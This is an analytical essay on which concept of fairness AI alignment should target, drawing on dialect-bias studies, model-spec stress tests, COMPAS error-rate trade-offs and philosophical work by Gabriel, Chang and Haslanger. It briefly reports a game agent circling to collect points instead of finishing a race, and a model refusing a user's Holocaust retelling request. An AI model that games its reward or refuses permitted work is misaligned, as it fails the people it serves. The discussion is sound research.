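Work from 2026 shows that prejudice about dialect persists in models newer than those in which researchers first found it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models label the sentiment of posts in African American English and standard English. It kept only posts whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, so that translation errors would not explain the results. The label still changed with the dialect for 13 to 48 per cent of these posts,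 depending on the model. Abdullah and Orji asked their ten models to describe possible tenants, neighbours and flatmates. On average, a negative adjective was about 17 per cent more probable after a sentence in African American English than after its standard equivalent. This effect was only modestly larger than the differences they found between people who like red and people who like blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" became more probable by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion about unfamiliar text than a stereotype.

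Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three post-trained models rate dialect and standard English versions of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three generally rated the standard English versions more favorably, and the gap usually grew when the models were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average. The gap grew less consistently for other versions of Llama.

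They also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found for overt prejudice. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. The largest gaps were in how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets seemed, and a model may have learned to avoid insulting African Americans without learning that their dialect is as articulate as any other. When the models rated tweets one at a time, though, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three.

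### Training on written principles

When developers train a model on written principles, a language model judges its answers. This lets developers apply a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec to far more answers than people could read. But the judge learned words like "harmful" from data on how people use them, so its operative concept of harm replaces that of human raters.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents fail to settle. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a thrilling story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. They collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Most of the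 models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests.

Some disagreement between different companies' models is expected because the companies have different principles, but OpenAI had trained five of the twelve models to follow the same document. Three judges from different companies checked whether these five models' answers complied with it, and Zhang and colleagues took the majority verdict. All five models passed on 76.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, but on only 17.9 per cent of the requests where the five disagreed strongly. All five failed on 1.1 per cent of the random sample and 5.1 per cent of the requests with strong disagreement.

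The 76.1 per cent figure suggests that the models mostly followed the document even when values conflicted. It doesn't show how much of this was due to training on the document, because there was no comparison with a model that lacked this training. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so the failures don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. The failures are better evidence about the document. For instance, it requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also restricts dangerous information, so a model that receives a risky but possibly legitimate request may break one rule or the other whatever it does.

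Other failures came from vague wording. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed social equity and another stressed the market. The judges found that both had broken the rule to take an objective point of view, though it is hard to see what an objective view of fair pricing would be. When a user asked for advice on making weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun. Some suggested safer means of protection and others offered no alternative, but the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

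The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of 5,000 answers, and o3 flagged 35.5 per cent. Agreement among the three judges was only moderate (0.42 on a version of kappa). In one case, a model refused to retell a user's great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the refusal as in the user's own interest, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that she was entitled to have her family's text rewritten. Training a model on Gemini's verdict would have taught it to refuse this request, and training on Claude's would have taught it to help, although both judges were applying the same document.

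These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may agree more often. But a better judge can't remove a contradiction from a document or find a definition it doesn't contain. Mahajan and colleagues, drawing on work by Buyl and others, point out that conflicting or vague principles leave annotators and training algorithms a great deal of discretion.

### What a single answer can show

Human feedback works best on faults that a rater can see in a single answer, such as a slur, a stereotype offered as a reason, or instructions for making a weapon. It can therefore change much of what a model says about fairness, and some of what it does. But if a model rates a tweet 3 out of 5 for intelligence, a rater has no reason to object unless she knows that the model gave the same remark a 4 when it was written in another dialect. Training on written principles has the same limitation if the judge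 sees one answer at a time.

One remedy is to train a model directly on its decisions in matched cases, but in one study this made those decisions more equal only in part. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions narrowed for about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, though most of these changes were small.

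Written principles can affect behaviour when their meaning is clear, as with the model that behaved better after it learned to state ethical principles. But the effect of a principle such as "recommend fair pay" depends on what the judge counts as fair. If the judge uses the employer's operative concept, it will reward a model for recommending the lowest wage nobody complains about and calling that wage fair.

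## Should alignment follow what people say they mean or what they do?

Suppose the employer gives a chatbot his handbook and his payroll, and asks it to propose fair salaries. The chatbot could apply the handbook's definition, equal pay for equal work, or follow the pattern in the payroll, where pay rises go to people who threaten to leave. A developer who trains a model to be fair makes the same choice for many more people.

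### Gabriel's six candidates

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things that an AI system might align with:

- **Instructions:** what a person tells the system to do.
- **Expressed intentions:** what the person means it to do.
- **Revealed preferences:** what the person's behaviour shows that he prefers.
- **Informed preferences:** what he would want if he were rational and well informed.
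- **Interests:** what is objectively good for him.
- **Values:** what the system morally ought to do, as the person or his society defines it.

When a system follows instructions too literally, it doesn't do what people intended. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and everything did. A program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

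The manifest concept corresponds only loosely to expressed intentions, and the operative concept only loosely to revealed preferences. When a school secretary tells a system to invite the parents, she intends to reach the children's caregivers, however she would define a parent. The system therefore has to use her operative concept to carry out her intention. If it used her definition, she would, like Midas, get what she literally asked for instead of what she wanted.

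Revealed preferences match the operative concept even less well, because the employer's payroll reflects his wish to save money as well as any idea he has of fairness.

Aligning a model with values doesn't avoid the choice between what people say and what they do either. A society defines fairness one way in its laws and speeches and another way in the wages it tolerates. Gabriel favoured principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, but people can endorse the same principle and apply it differently.

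### The case for the stated concept

An employee who suspects she is underpaid can read the definition in the handbook, compare her job with a colleague's, and quote the definition to her employer. If the chatbot had taken its standard from the payroll, she would have nothing to quote, and even the employer might not know what the standard was. Staff can also argue about a written definition before anyone applies it, for instance by asking whether night work counts as equal to day work.

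A stated standard also keeps a mistake from becoming a precedent. Suppose the employer underpays 10 of his 100 staff, and none of them complain. He has made ten mistakes by the handbook's definition. A system that learns from the payroll does not count these as mistakes, so it recommends similar pay next year and then has twice as many examples of underpayment to learn from.

Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences strengthen this case. Some people prefer things that harm them, and some want to harm others. People who have had few opportunities may also come to expect very little, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. If the quiet employees don't complain because they have never known better pay, a system that treats their silence as a sign of fairness makes their low expectations the standard for fair pay.

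These advantages depend on who wrote the statement and how much it settles. The employer wrote his handbook alone, so his staff can hold him to it, but they never agreed to it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as equal work.

### The case for the practised concept

Two porters have the same job title, but their manager pays one of them more for working nights. The handbook mentions only equal work, and the manager has never thought to state the exception for night work, though he would recognise it at once. A system that took the shared title to mean equal work would give them the same wage, and both porters might call that unfair.

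People's practice also involves skill that no definition can supply. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of judging whether a research paper is novel, which requires comparing it with what the field already knows. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to achieve. An experienced referee or nurse can make these judgments, and her verdicts show how to make them, whereas a dictionary can only mention the comparisons involved.

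However, Gabriel notes that people's choices reveal their preferences only about situations they actually meet, which leaves out many emergencies. People may also not want a machine to do what they accept from one another. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people sometimes judged humans and AI systems differently. A family might forgive a teacher who records some late arrivals and overlooks others, but object to software that does the same across the district.

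### "Parent" and "person"

Haslanger's examples show that alignment should not always follow what people say they mean, or always follow what they do. A school that followed its stated concept of a parent would leave out the grandmothers and guardians it includes in practice. The school could fix this by writing "parents and carers", but only after somebody noticed that it was already including them.

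Charles Mills's reading of "all persons are equal" supports the opposite conclusion. A system in the society he describes might be told to treat all persons equally when deciding whose testimony a court will hear. If it learned who counts as a person from the courts' past decisions, it would admit white men and turn other people away, and it might predict the judges' decisions almost perfectly. The stated principle is a better guide than that practice, even though it doesn't define "person", because anyone the court turned away could ask which requirement for being a person she failed to meet.

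A defender of practice might answer that the judges' practice was not the only one, since the people they excluded presumably counted themselves as persons. That is right, but then nobody can "follow the practice" without first choosing whose practice to follow.

Two simple rules would handle both examples but fail in other cases. The first is to choose whichever concept includes more people. A wider concept can be worse, as at Love Canal, where officials applied "clean" to land that was still polluted and the residents needed the narrower concept. The second is to follow the stated concept in courts and other institutions that exist to secure justice, and the practice everywhere else. This fails when the official rule is harsh and the people who apply it are kind, as with the teacher who won't mark a girl tardy for being two minutes late.

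### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences of any kind the target of alignment. A preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Those reasons usually involve concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. Without the reasons, a system can't tell how someone's preferences should extend to a new case.

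Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and finally decides. The employer might judge that a rise would be fair, weigh that against its cost, and decide not to give it. The payroll records only the last stage, but he applies his concept of fairness in the first. They add that some options can't be ranked at all, and give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

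Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe human feedback as preferences. Raters who say which answer is more harmless or follows the instructions better are applying a standard, and may not be saying which answer they would like to receive. Adding up these judgements as if they were preferences can cause serious errors. If most raters are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, for example, a majority vote will train the model to allow them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom such material harms most, partly because they are likely to know more about its effects.

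On their view, preferences are therefore evidence of values, and a system should be aligned with standards for its role that the people it affects have negotiated. A general assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. But according to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, most AI systems deployed at scale are still built on the assumption that matching human preferences means matching human values.

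The best reply is that preferences are harder to fake than agreement. Staff and managers could both agree to "fair pay" because each understood the words differently. Asking them to choose between actual salary proposals would expose the disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, since they still treat preferences as evidence and allow that a learned reward function may be adequate for a narrow task, such as buying groceries. But negotiators who want an agreement on fairness must then settle specific cases as well as wording.

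They also expect some negotiations to fail. They say that when a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can use its own. When it does affect outsiders, they suggest following the norms that people *would* agree on. A system that does this has to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, and its prediction will depend on whether it models the negotiators as using the concepts they state or the ones they apply in practice.

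### Chang's case for designing around values

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, sees two mistakes about values in current AI design. The first, as Cheng summarises it in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, is to pursue a value through a non-evaluative stand-in. For example, a company that wants the best candidate might build a program that looks for CVs like those of its current staff. The program then marks down good applicants who don't resemble them. Chang argues that no such stand-in can track a value across a wide range of circumstances. She wants systems that process facts about values directly, with a separate specialised system for each kind of normative problem.

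Her argument counts against copying practice, because resemblance to past decisions is such a stand-in. It counts equally against some definitions, such as "the same salary for the same job title", which contains no evaluative word and gives the wrong result in the night porter's case.

The second mistake is to assume that two options must be equal if neither is better. Suppose a program gives a brilliant but erratic candidate and a steady, unexciting one 7.0 points each. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, worth 0.1 points, would make that candidate the better choice. Yet a hiring committee might still be torn after learning that the steady candidate had also taken a short course. Chang calls such options *on a par*: the committee can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. In the New Statesman she put the general point as "There is no meterstick of human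 values." She makes the same point in Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), where she accepts that lengths and weights must be greater, less or equal but denies that values fit the same pattern.

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can give themselves more reason to choose one by committing to it. A machine can't make that commitment for them, even if it might predict it, so it should leave the choice to them.

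Stephen Downes objects that it is unclear which human values Chang means, and that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities rather than two. The second objection misses her point, because a program that gives each candidate a single score will still treat any two as better, worse or equal, however many it weighs. His first objection is stronger. A system that processes facts about fairness needs someone to supply them, and if that person is the employer, he may instead supply facts about which wages draw complaints.

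Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observation about raters suggests another reply. Developers already collect evaluative judgements when they ask whether an answer is harmless, so human feedback isn't based entirely on stand-ins. Chang could answer that a reward model may learn some surface feature that happens to accompany those judgements, such as a confident tone. But researchers can test whether it has, so her claim that the method *must* fail is hard to establish in advance.

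### Krueger's case for analysing concepts

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, proposed that philosophers help alignment by analysing the concepts it depends on. Analysing every morally significant concept would be daunting, but he hoped a small set would be enough, perhaps including *corrigibility* (whether a system lets people correct it). Researchers would list the concepts that matter for safety, search the philosophical literature on each, and try to turn the results into mathematics or algorithms. He thought at least one person should work on this full-time.

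The analysis might show that a concept has a simple core, which programmers could build on. It might also reveal several concepts under one name. Krueger's example is number. Cardinal numbers give the size of a collection, and ordinal numbers give a position in a sequence. The two correspond for finite collections but not for infinite ones. Manifest and operative concepts can likewise match until an unusual case arises. If a concept has no simple core, developers would probably have to rely on machine learning.

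Critics have called conceptual analysis a complete failure, and even a successful analysis may describe the wrong concept. Analysts who consult only their intuitions will recover the manifest concept and may never notice how people apply it. This could affect even the technical concepts on Krueger's list. For instance, people might define a side effect as any unintended change, but in practice count only the changes they mind. The best defence of his proposal is that analysts can also examine people's verdicts, and so could find the difference between definition and use before anyone built a system around the wrong concept. The developer would still have to choose between two well-defined concepts.

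### Reporting the gap and asking

A system could leave that choice to the person it works for. Suppose the chatbot finds 40 pairs of employees who do the same job for different pay, and in 36 of them the lower-paid person has never complained. It could show the employer some of these pairs alongside his definition and ask which standard he wants it to use. He might raise the lower salaries or rewrite the handbook. He might also explain that some of the jobs differ in a way the chatbot missed, so the gap is smaller than it looked.

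Chang's team is building something similar. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment system that flags a hard choice and asks the hiring committee what matters most in it. The answer settles that case and changes how the system handles later ones. The project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it can't yet show whether the approach works in a real firm. It also addresses a different sort of question, because a committee may be torn between two candidates even if everyone's stated and practised concepts agree.

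Asking takes time, and people who get too many questions stop reading them. A system could ask only when the expected cost of a wrong guess is higher than the cost of the question. Say a wrong guess about which concept the employer wants would cost £500, and the time he spends answering costs £10. If the guess has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.1 × £500, or £50, so the system should ask. At 99 per cent, the expected loss is £5, so it should guess. But the £500 figure depends on the concept in dispute. If it is what a quiet employee loses through low pay, the handbook's definition counts it as a cost of unfairness, but under the concept the employer applies in practice her pay was fair, so there was no such cost and no reason to ask.

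The wording of a question can also influence the answer. An employer could easily say yes to both "Should I apply your equal pay policy consistently?" and "Should I keep your flexibility over pay?" *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates the preferences it seems to reveal, and that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Showing the employer actual pairs of employees, with both standards described in neutral words, would reduce this influence but not remove it, because the system would still choose which pairs to show.

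Asking is sometimes impractical. The system may not have the payroll it would need to detect the gap. A moderation system may have to handle thousands of posts a minute, and in an emergency there may be nobody to ask. In these cases, developers can put the question in advance to the people who set the policy, and have the system report afterwards where the two concepts gave different results.

Until someone answers, the system needs a default, and no default is neutral. It might act only where both concepts agree. The moderators' website would then remove threats but leave insults to immigrants up for review, following the written rule even though the moderators' practice is to remove such insults. A school could send its letters to both progenitors and caregivers for a little extra postage. But if a court has ordered a father to stay away from his child, a letter with the date and place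 of a school meeting could put the child in danger.

The system must also decide whom to ask. The employer gains from low wages, and his staff may want a different standard. In the society that Mills describes, a system could have reported the gap to the judges and asked which concept of a person they wanted. They might have sincerely chosen the narrow one. The people they excluded would probably have answered differently, but if the system had learned whose testimony to count by following the judges, it would have had no reason to ask those people.

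## Should alignment aim at the concept people ought to use?

The target concept of fairness is, by definition, the one people should use, so it is hard to argue that a model should aim at any other. But this definition doesn't identify which concept that is. The employer, his staff and the chatbot's developer could all agree that the chatbot should apply the right concept of fair pay and still disagree about every salary.

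The advice has some content, because someone who accepts it can't defend a model's verdicts just by showing that they match the handbook or the payroll. It could also be wrong, because the concept people should use with one another may be the wrong one for a machine, as with the teacher who overlooks some late arrivals. But it gives little guidance until we know who identifies the target and what evidence would show that they had got it wrong. A model told only to use the right concept of fairness will have to work out which concept that is, most likely from the usage data it learned from.

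### Fairness and its measures

Software that makes decisions about people needs something it can compute, but fairness is what social scientists call a *construct*, an abstraction that they have to infer from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms attributed to biased software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. For example, American hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest needs, but the software selected those whose care it predicted would cost the most. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

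Some checks can expose a bad measure even if people disagree about how to define what it measures. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and people can see that something was wrong with the score without a full theory of good teaching.

Fairness is harder to check because it is *essentially contested*, meaning that people understand it in different, sometimes conflicting ways. Two researchers who share an understanding of fairness may disagree about how to measure it, and better data might settle that disagreement. If they understand fairness differently, they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach think that the best-known arguments over fairness measures are really about values, and that holding them in mathematical terms shuts out the people the software affects.

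The same problem can recur within a definition. One popular standard requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but people also disagree about what makes two people similar. As the night porter's case showed, this is also true of "equal work" in the employer's handbook.

### Two equalities that conflict

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

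Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right. Four quantities describe how a rating works within a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.
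- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk.

They must satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of N people. Of the pN who reoffend, the program rates pN(1 − FNR) high risk. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly rated high risk, and dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

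Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high risk, and don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A high-risk rating is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard, *predictive parity*. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. That violates the standard behind ProPublica's complaint, *error-rate balance*, which requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate each to be the same in both groups. If both rates were instead 0.2 in both groups, the program would rate 160 people in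 group B high risk wrongly and 160 correctly. A high-risk rating would then be right 80 per cent of the time in group A but only half the time in group B.

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate, or if everyone with a high-risk rating goes on to reoffend. Neither was true of the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in Chouldechova's data. The base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If the positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual disparity was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white ones.

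Even the base rate depends on a choice of measure. COMPAS counts someone as reoffending if the police arrest her again within two years. Jacobs and Wallach object that this includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the first will have a higher base rate even if people in both behave the same way.

We can't determine from usage data which equality matters. A man who goes to jail because of a mistaken rating may call it unfair that people like him suffer such mistakes more often. A judge may call it unfair that the same rating means different things for different defendants. Both use the word in an ordinary way. Most people would probably endorse both principles if asked, in which case almost no program can satisfy the manifest concept of fairness. A survey could show which principle people would rather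 give up, but that would only measure popularity. Text contains arguments for each side, and a model trained on them may explain them well, but somebody still has to judge which side's arguments are better.

### From a conception to a measure

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose a way to defend such a choice. They argue that reporting every available measure isn't enough, because someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. They recommend starting with the concept's *normative function*, the reason the concept is worth having, which may differ from what it actually does in a society. An investigator picks the conception of fairness that best serves this function in the given setting, and only then looks for a quantity that tracks what matters under that conception.

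A bank that uses software to approve loans could approve two groups at the same rate, or it could equalise their false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a conception of fairness from John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. In simulations, equalising the approval rates sometimes gave people in the disadvantaged group loans they couldn't afford, and defaulting could harm them more than wider access to loans helped. On Rawls's conception, the bank should therefore give most weight to false positives. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may matter most, because a patient whose illness goes undetected doesn't get treatment. In hiring, Rawls's demand for equal opportunity comes first, so the fairness measure should test whether an applicant's social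 background affects her chances.

The choice of measure depends mostly on the conception of fairness, as their discussion of insurance also shows. If fairness means that everyone shares all the risks, as in some health insurance, premiums should be the same for everybody. If it means that people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, a careless young driver can fairly pay more than a cautious old one. To choose between these measures, an insurer has to choose between the two ideas of solidarity.

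Critics can challenge specific parts of this procedure. They can dispute the simulations, argue that Rawls is the wrong guide to lending, or ask who the worst-off are. That last question is difficult for COMPAS, because high-risk ratings can hurt defendants and low-risk ratings can hurt future victims. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the argument about loans relies on Rawls's influence and doesn't defend his conception.

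Their account of what fairness is for is also too loose to determine which conception is right. They suggest that the most important function of fairness is to guide how people treat one another and so promote social harmony and trust. The employer could say that his concept, pay that nobody complains about, promotes harmony. We would have to reply that harmony doesn't count when employees stay quiet out of fear. That is a good reply, but it already relies on a judgement about what is fair.

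### Who identifies the target?

Perhaps the target concept is the one people would settle on after ideal reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a version of this for all of humanity, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This view fits Haslanger's lyrics example, where the target is what she would endorse on reflection. It also explains how everybody could be wrong about fairness at once.

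No one has reflected under these conditions, so a system would have to predict the result, and nobody could check the prediction. An employee told that she would accept her pay if she were wiser would have no way to answer. The system would also need to know which changes in a person count as improvements. Learning a relevant fact presumably does, and giving in to a persistent salesman doesn't. But a judge who becomes less sympathetic after reading thousands of case files may have become wiser or merely more callous, and deciding which takes the kind of value judgement that the method was supposed to provide. People might also never agree, since two people can understand Chouldechova's equation perfectly and still disagree about which quantities should be equal.

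A modest version avoids some of these problems. Researchers could show people the table of groups A and B, give them time to think and talk, and see whether they changed their minds about fair risk ratings. The results would be evidence about the effects of real but limited reflection.

A second approach relies on a fair procedure. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) looks for fair principles rather than true ones. A post by the AI company DeepMind (2020) describes three ways to look for them: an overlap between people's moral beliefs, a "veil of ignorance", and social choice, which combines people's views, for instance by voting. The post gives human rights as an example of an overlap, because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

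An overlap wouldn't settle the dispute about COMPAS, since both sides presumably agree that courts should not discriminate by race. A vote would settle it, but might let a majority choose the errors that fall on a minority. Behind the veil of ignorance, another of Rawls's ideas, people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. This removes their reason to favour their own group, but their choice can still depend on how cautious they are. Suppose a court can buy either the program in the table or a rival that wrongly rates 12 per cent of non-reoffenders high risk in both groups. Both programs miss the same share of reoffenders. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 1,300 people who don't reoffend has a 10.8 per cent chance of a wrong rating under the first program (140 out of 1,300) and a 12 per cent chance under the rival. She will choose the first if she wants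 the best odds overall, but the rival if she is mainly worried about ending up in group A, where the first program's rate is 20 per cent.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, nevertheless think that AI systems should be aligned with the products of fair processes. They argue that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance and doesn't justify its behaviour to the people it affects. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify the principles. One advantage of a procedure over ideal reflection is that outsiders can check whom the organisers invited and whether anyone answered the objections. The underpaid employee can also take part, instead of being told what a wiser version of her would have said.

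Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel largely sets aside who would control the procedure and who would put its results into practice. The procedure also has to be *fair*, which seems circular because judging that already requires a concept of fairness. By the employer's usual concept, a staff consultation is fair as long as nobody complains about it. The circularity is less serious than it looks, because people who disagree about fair pay can usually agree that it is unfair to count some votes twice or to sack people for objecting, and a procedure can start from points like these.

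A well-run assembly can still choose badly, so a fair procedure is better evidence that a developer is entitled to use the chosen concept than that people ought to use it. Gabriel can accept this, since he wasn't looking for the true principles. But the assembly could still have missed the target concept in Haslanger's sense, which gives people a reason to reopen its decision.

The quickest approach is for the developer to write the standard into a document. If the document is public, anyone can quote it and criticise it. The developer still has to decide how to treat words such as "good" and "harmful". If it leaves them undefined, the annotators will again decide what they cover. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges and argues that annotators' decisions get too little scrutiny. Judges usually have to give reasons, and other courts can overrule them. If the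 developer says that moral words have their ordinary meanings, it leaves open whether an ordinary value word means what people profess, what they apply, or something they only partly grasp. If it defines fairness as, say, equal false positive rates, the definition is clear enough to test but may be wrong.

When developers write down a target concept, it also becomes their manifest concept, and the trained model may apply a different one. Jacobs (2021) points out in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that choosing a measure often involves important decisions that go unnoticed. A firm that measures job applicants' quality by their average salary over the past three years has in effect decided to carry existing pay gaps forward, possibly without anyone explicitly agreeing to it. She adds that calling a system "fair" under a narrow definition can make inequities worse, because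 the label makes unequal results look acceptable.

A developer can combine these approaches by showing defendants, victims and judges what must be given up to achieve each kind of equality, letting them argue, and publishing the standard they choose along with the dissenters' reasons. That standard would have more authority than the developer's own opinion, though the developer would still have chosen the participants.

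### Is there anything to revise?

All three approaches assume that people can ask which concept of fairness would serve them best. *Politics, Words, and Concepts* (2024) argues that this is a mistake because a concept's only purpose is to pick things out, and what we then say about those things, justly or unjustly, is a separate matter. It also argues that people can't change the concepts they have. Someone trying to revise her concept of a woman would have to think "woman should mean such-and-such", but "woman" in that thought would still refer to whatever it referred to before, so she could form an additional concept but not alter the old one.

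The essay accepts that people can change words and laws, as legislatures have done with "marriage" and "rape", and that is nearly all a developer needs. A developer who retrains a model to call certain wages unfair changes, from outside, which distinction governs the model's use of the word, so the model never has to think the incoherent thought. If the essay is right, this is more accurately described as choosing a different concept for the word than as improving a concept, but a court would still have to choose between COMPAS and its rivals.

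A further objection is that building a moral or political claim into a definition makes the claim trivial. If "woman" means someone who is subordinated, then "women are subordinated" is no more informative than "bachelors are unmarried". That is true of this one sentence, but finding out who is subordinated would still take investigation. Similarly, we can learn that the cleaners' pay is unfair even if "unfair" means "unjustified" by definition. The objection is also a useful warning for moderators. If a website defines "harmful" as "what we should remove", then telling a user that her post was harmful doesn't explain why it was removed. A system can avoid this by also reporting what it found, such as an insult aimed at immigrants.

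### The risks of revising political words

Flanigan and Davis (2022), in *Plain Language Politics*, think revising political concepts is possible but usually a bad idea. One of their examples is Jamie, who tells people that buying a home is racist because it may help keep neighbourhoods segregated. Listeners who think of racism as personal prejudice will take this as an accusation. Flanigan and Davis cite research in which moral language hardened partisan positions and people rejected ideas they associated with their opponents. They expect most revisions to fail for similar reasons, and think the successful ones usually follow social changes instead of causing them. They also consider the practice inegalitarian, because it favours the way elites talk, and disrespectful, because it denies other people's authority over their own words.

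Most of the evidence they cite for a backlash is indirect, since it concerns partisanship in general and not what happens when someone proposes a new meaning for a word. But their worry about respect applies fairly strongly to a chatbot. If the employer asks for fair salaries and the chatbot substitutes an improved concept of fairness without telling him, it answers a question he didn't ask. A small group of highly educated people at one company may have chosen that concept for millions of users.

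Flanigan and Davis recommend arguing for reform in words that everyone understands the same way. The chatbot could tell the employer that two cleaners do the same work and that one earns £3,000 less a year, and he could consider this without first agreeing on a definition of fairness. They concede that plain language has risks too, because it may reflect existing injustices. Plain language also can't help a system that has to act. A court's risk program will satisfy one equality but not the other, however plainly the court describes it.

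### More than one target

There may also be no single concept that people ought to use. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins argued that Haslanger's definition of "woman" leaves out some trans women, and that feminists need two target concepts, one for gender as a social class and one for gender as an identity. Fairness seems to need more than one target concept too, if a bank should worry most about bad loans and a hospital about missed diagnoses.

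This counts against training one definition of "fair" into a model that serves banks, hospitals and courts. Alignment can still aim at target concepts, since the definition of a target concept already refers to people's purposes. But a model with several targets has to identify which purpose is relevant, and it may choose badly when a request serves two purposes at once.

Dividing concepts can also become too easy. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine a useless split of justice into a-justice, for decision procedures whose names begin with a letter from A to M, and b-justice, for the rest. They suggest dividing a concept only where the division follows some regularity in the world, as it does between fair outcomes and fair procedures. A firm that filled its vacancies by lottery would give every applicant an equal chance but ignore their merits, and most people would want to be able to criticise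 the procedure separately from the outcome.

Wanting to save money doesn't entitle the employer to decide what "fairness" means for his staff, who would bear the cost. This objection applies even if he claims that payroll needs its own concept of fairness too, and even though low wages that nobody contests do follow a regularity and serve his purpose.

### When a model revises a concept itself

A capable model might find inconsistencies in how people use "fair" and develop a better concept than any of theirs. It might also be mistaken, and everyone who relied on it would then make the same mistake. A thousand employers with their own bad ideas of fair pay make different errors, some of them generous, and an employee can leave one for another. If they all relied on a chatbot that treats night work as no harder than day work, all their night porters would be underpaid, and moving from one of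 these employers to another wouldn't help.

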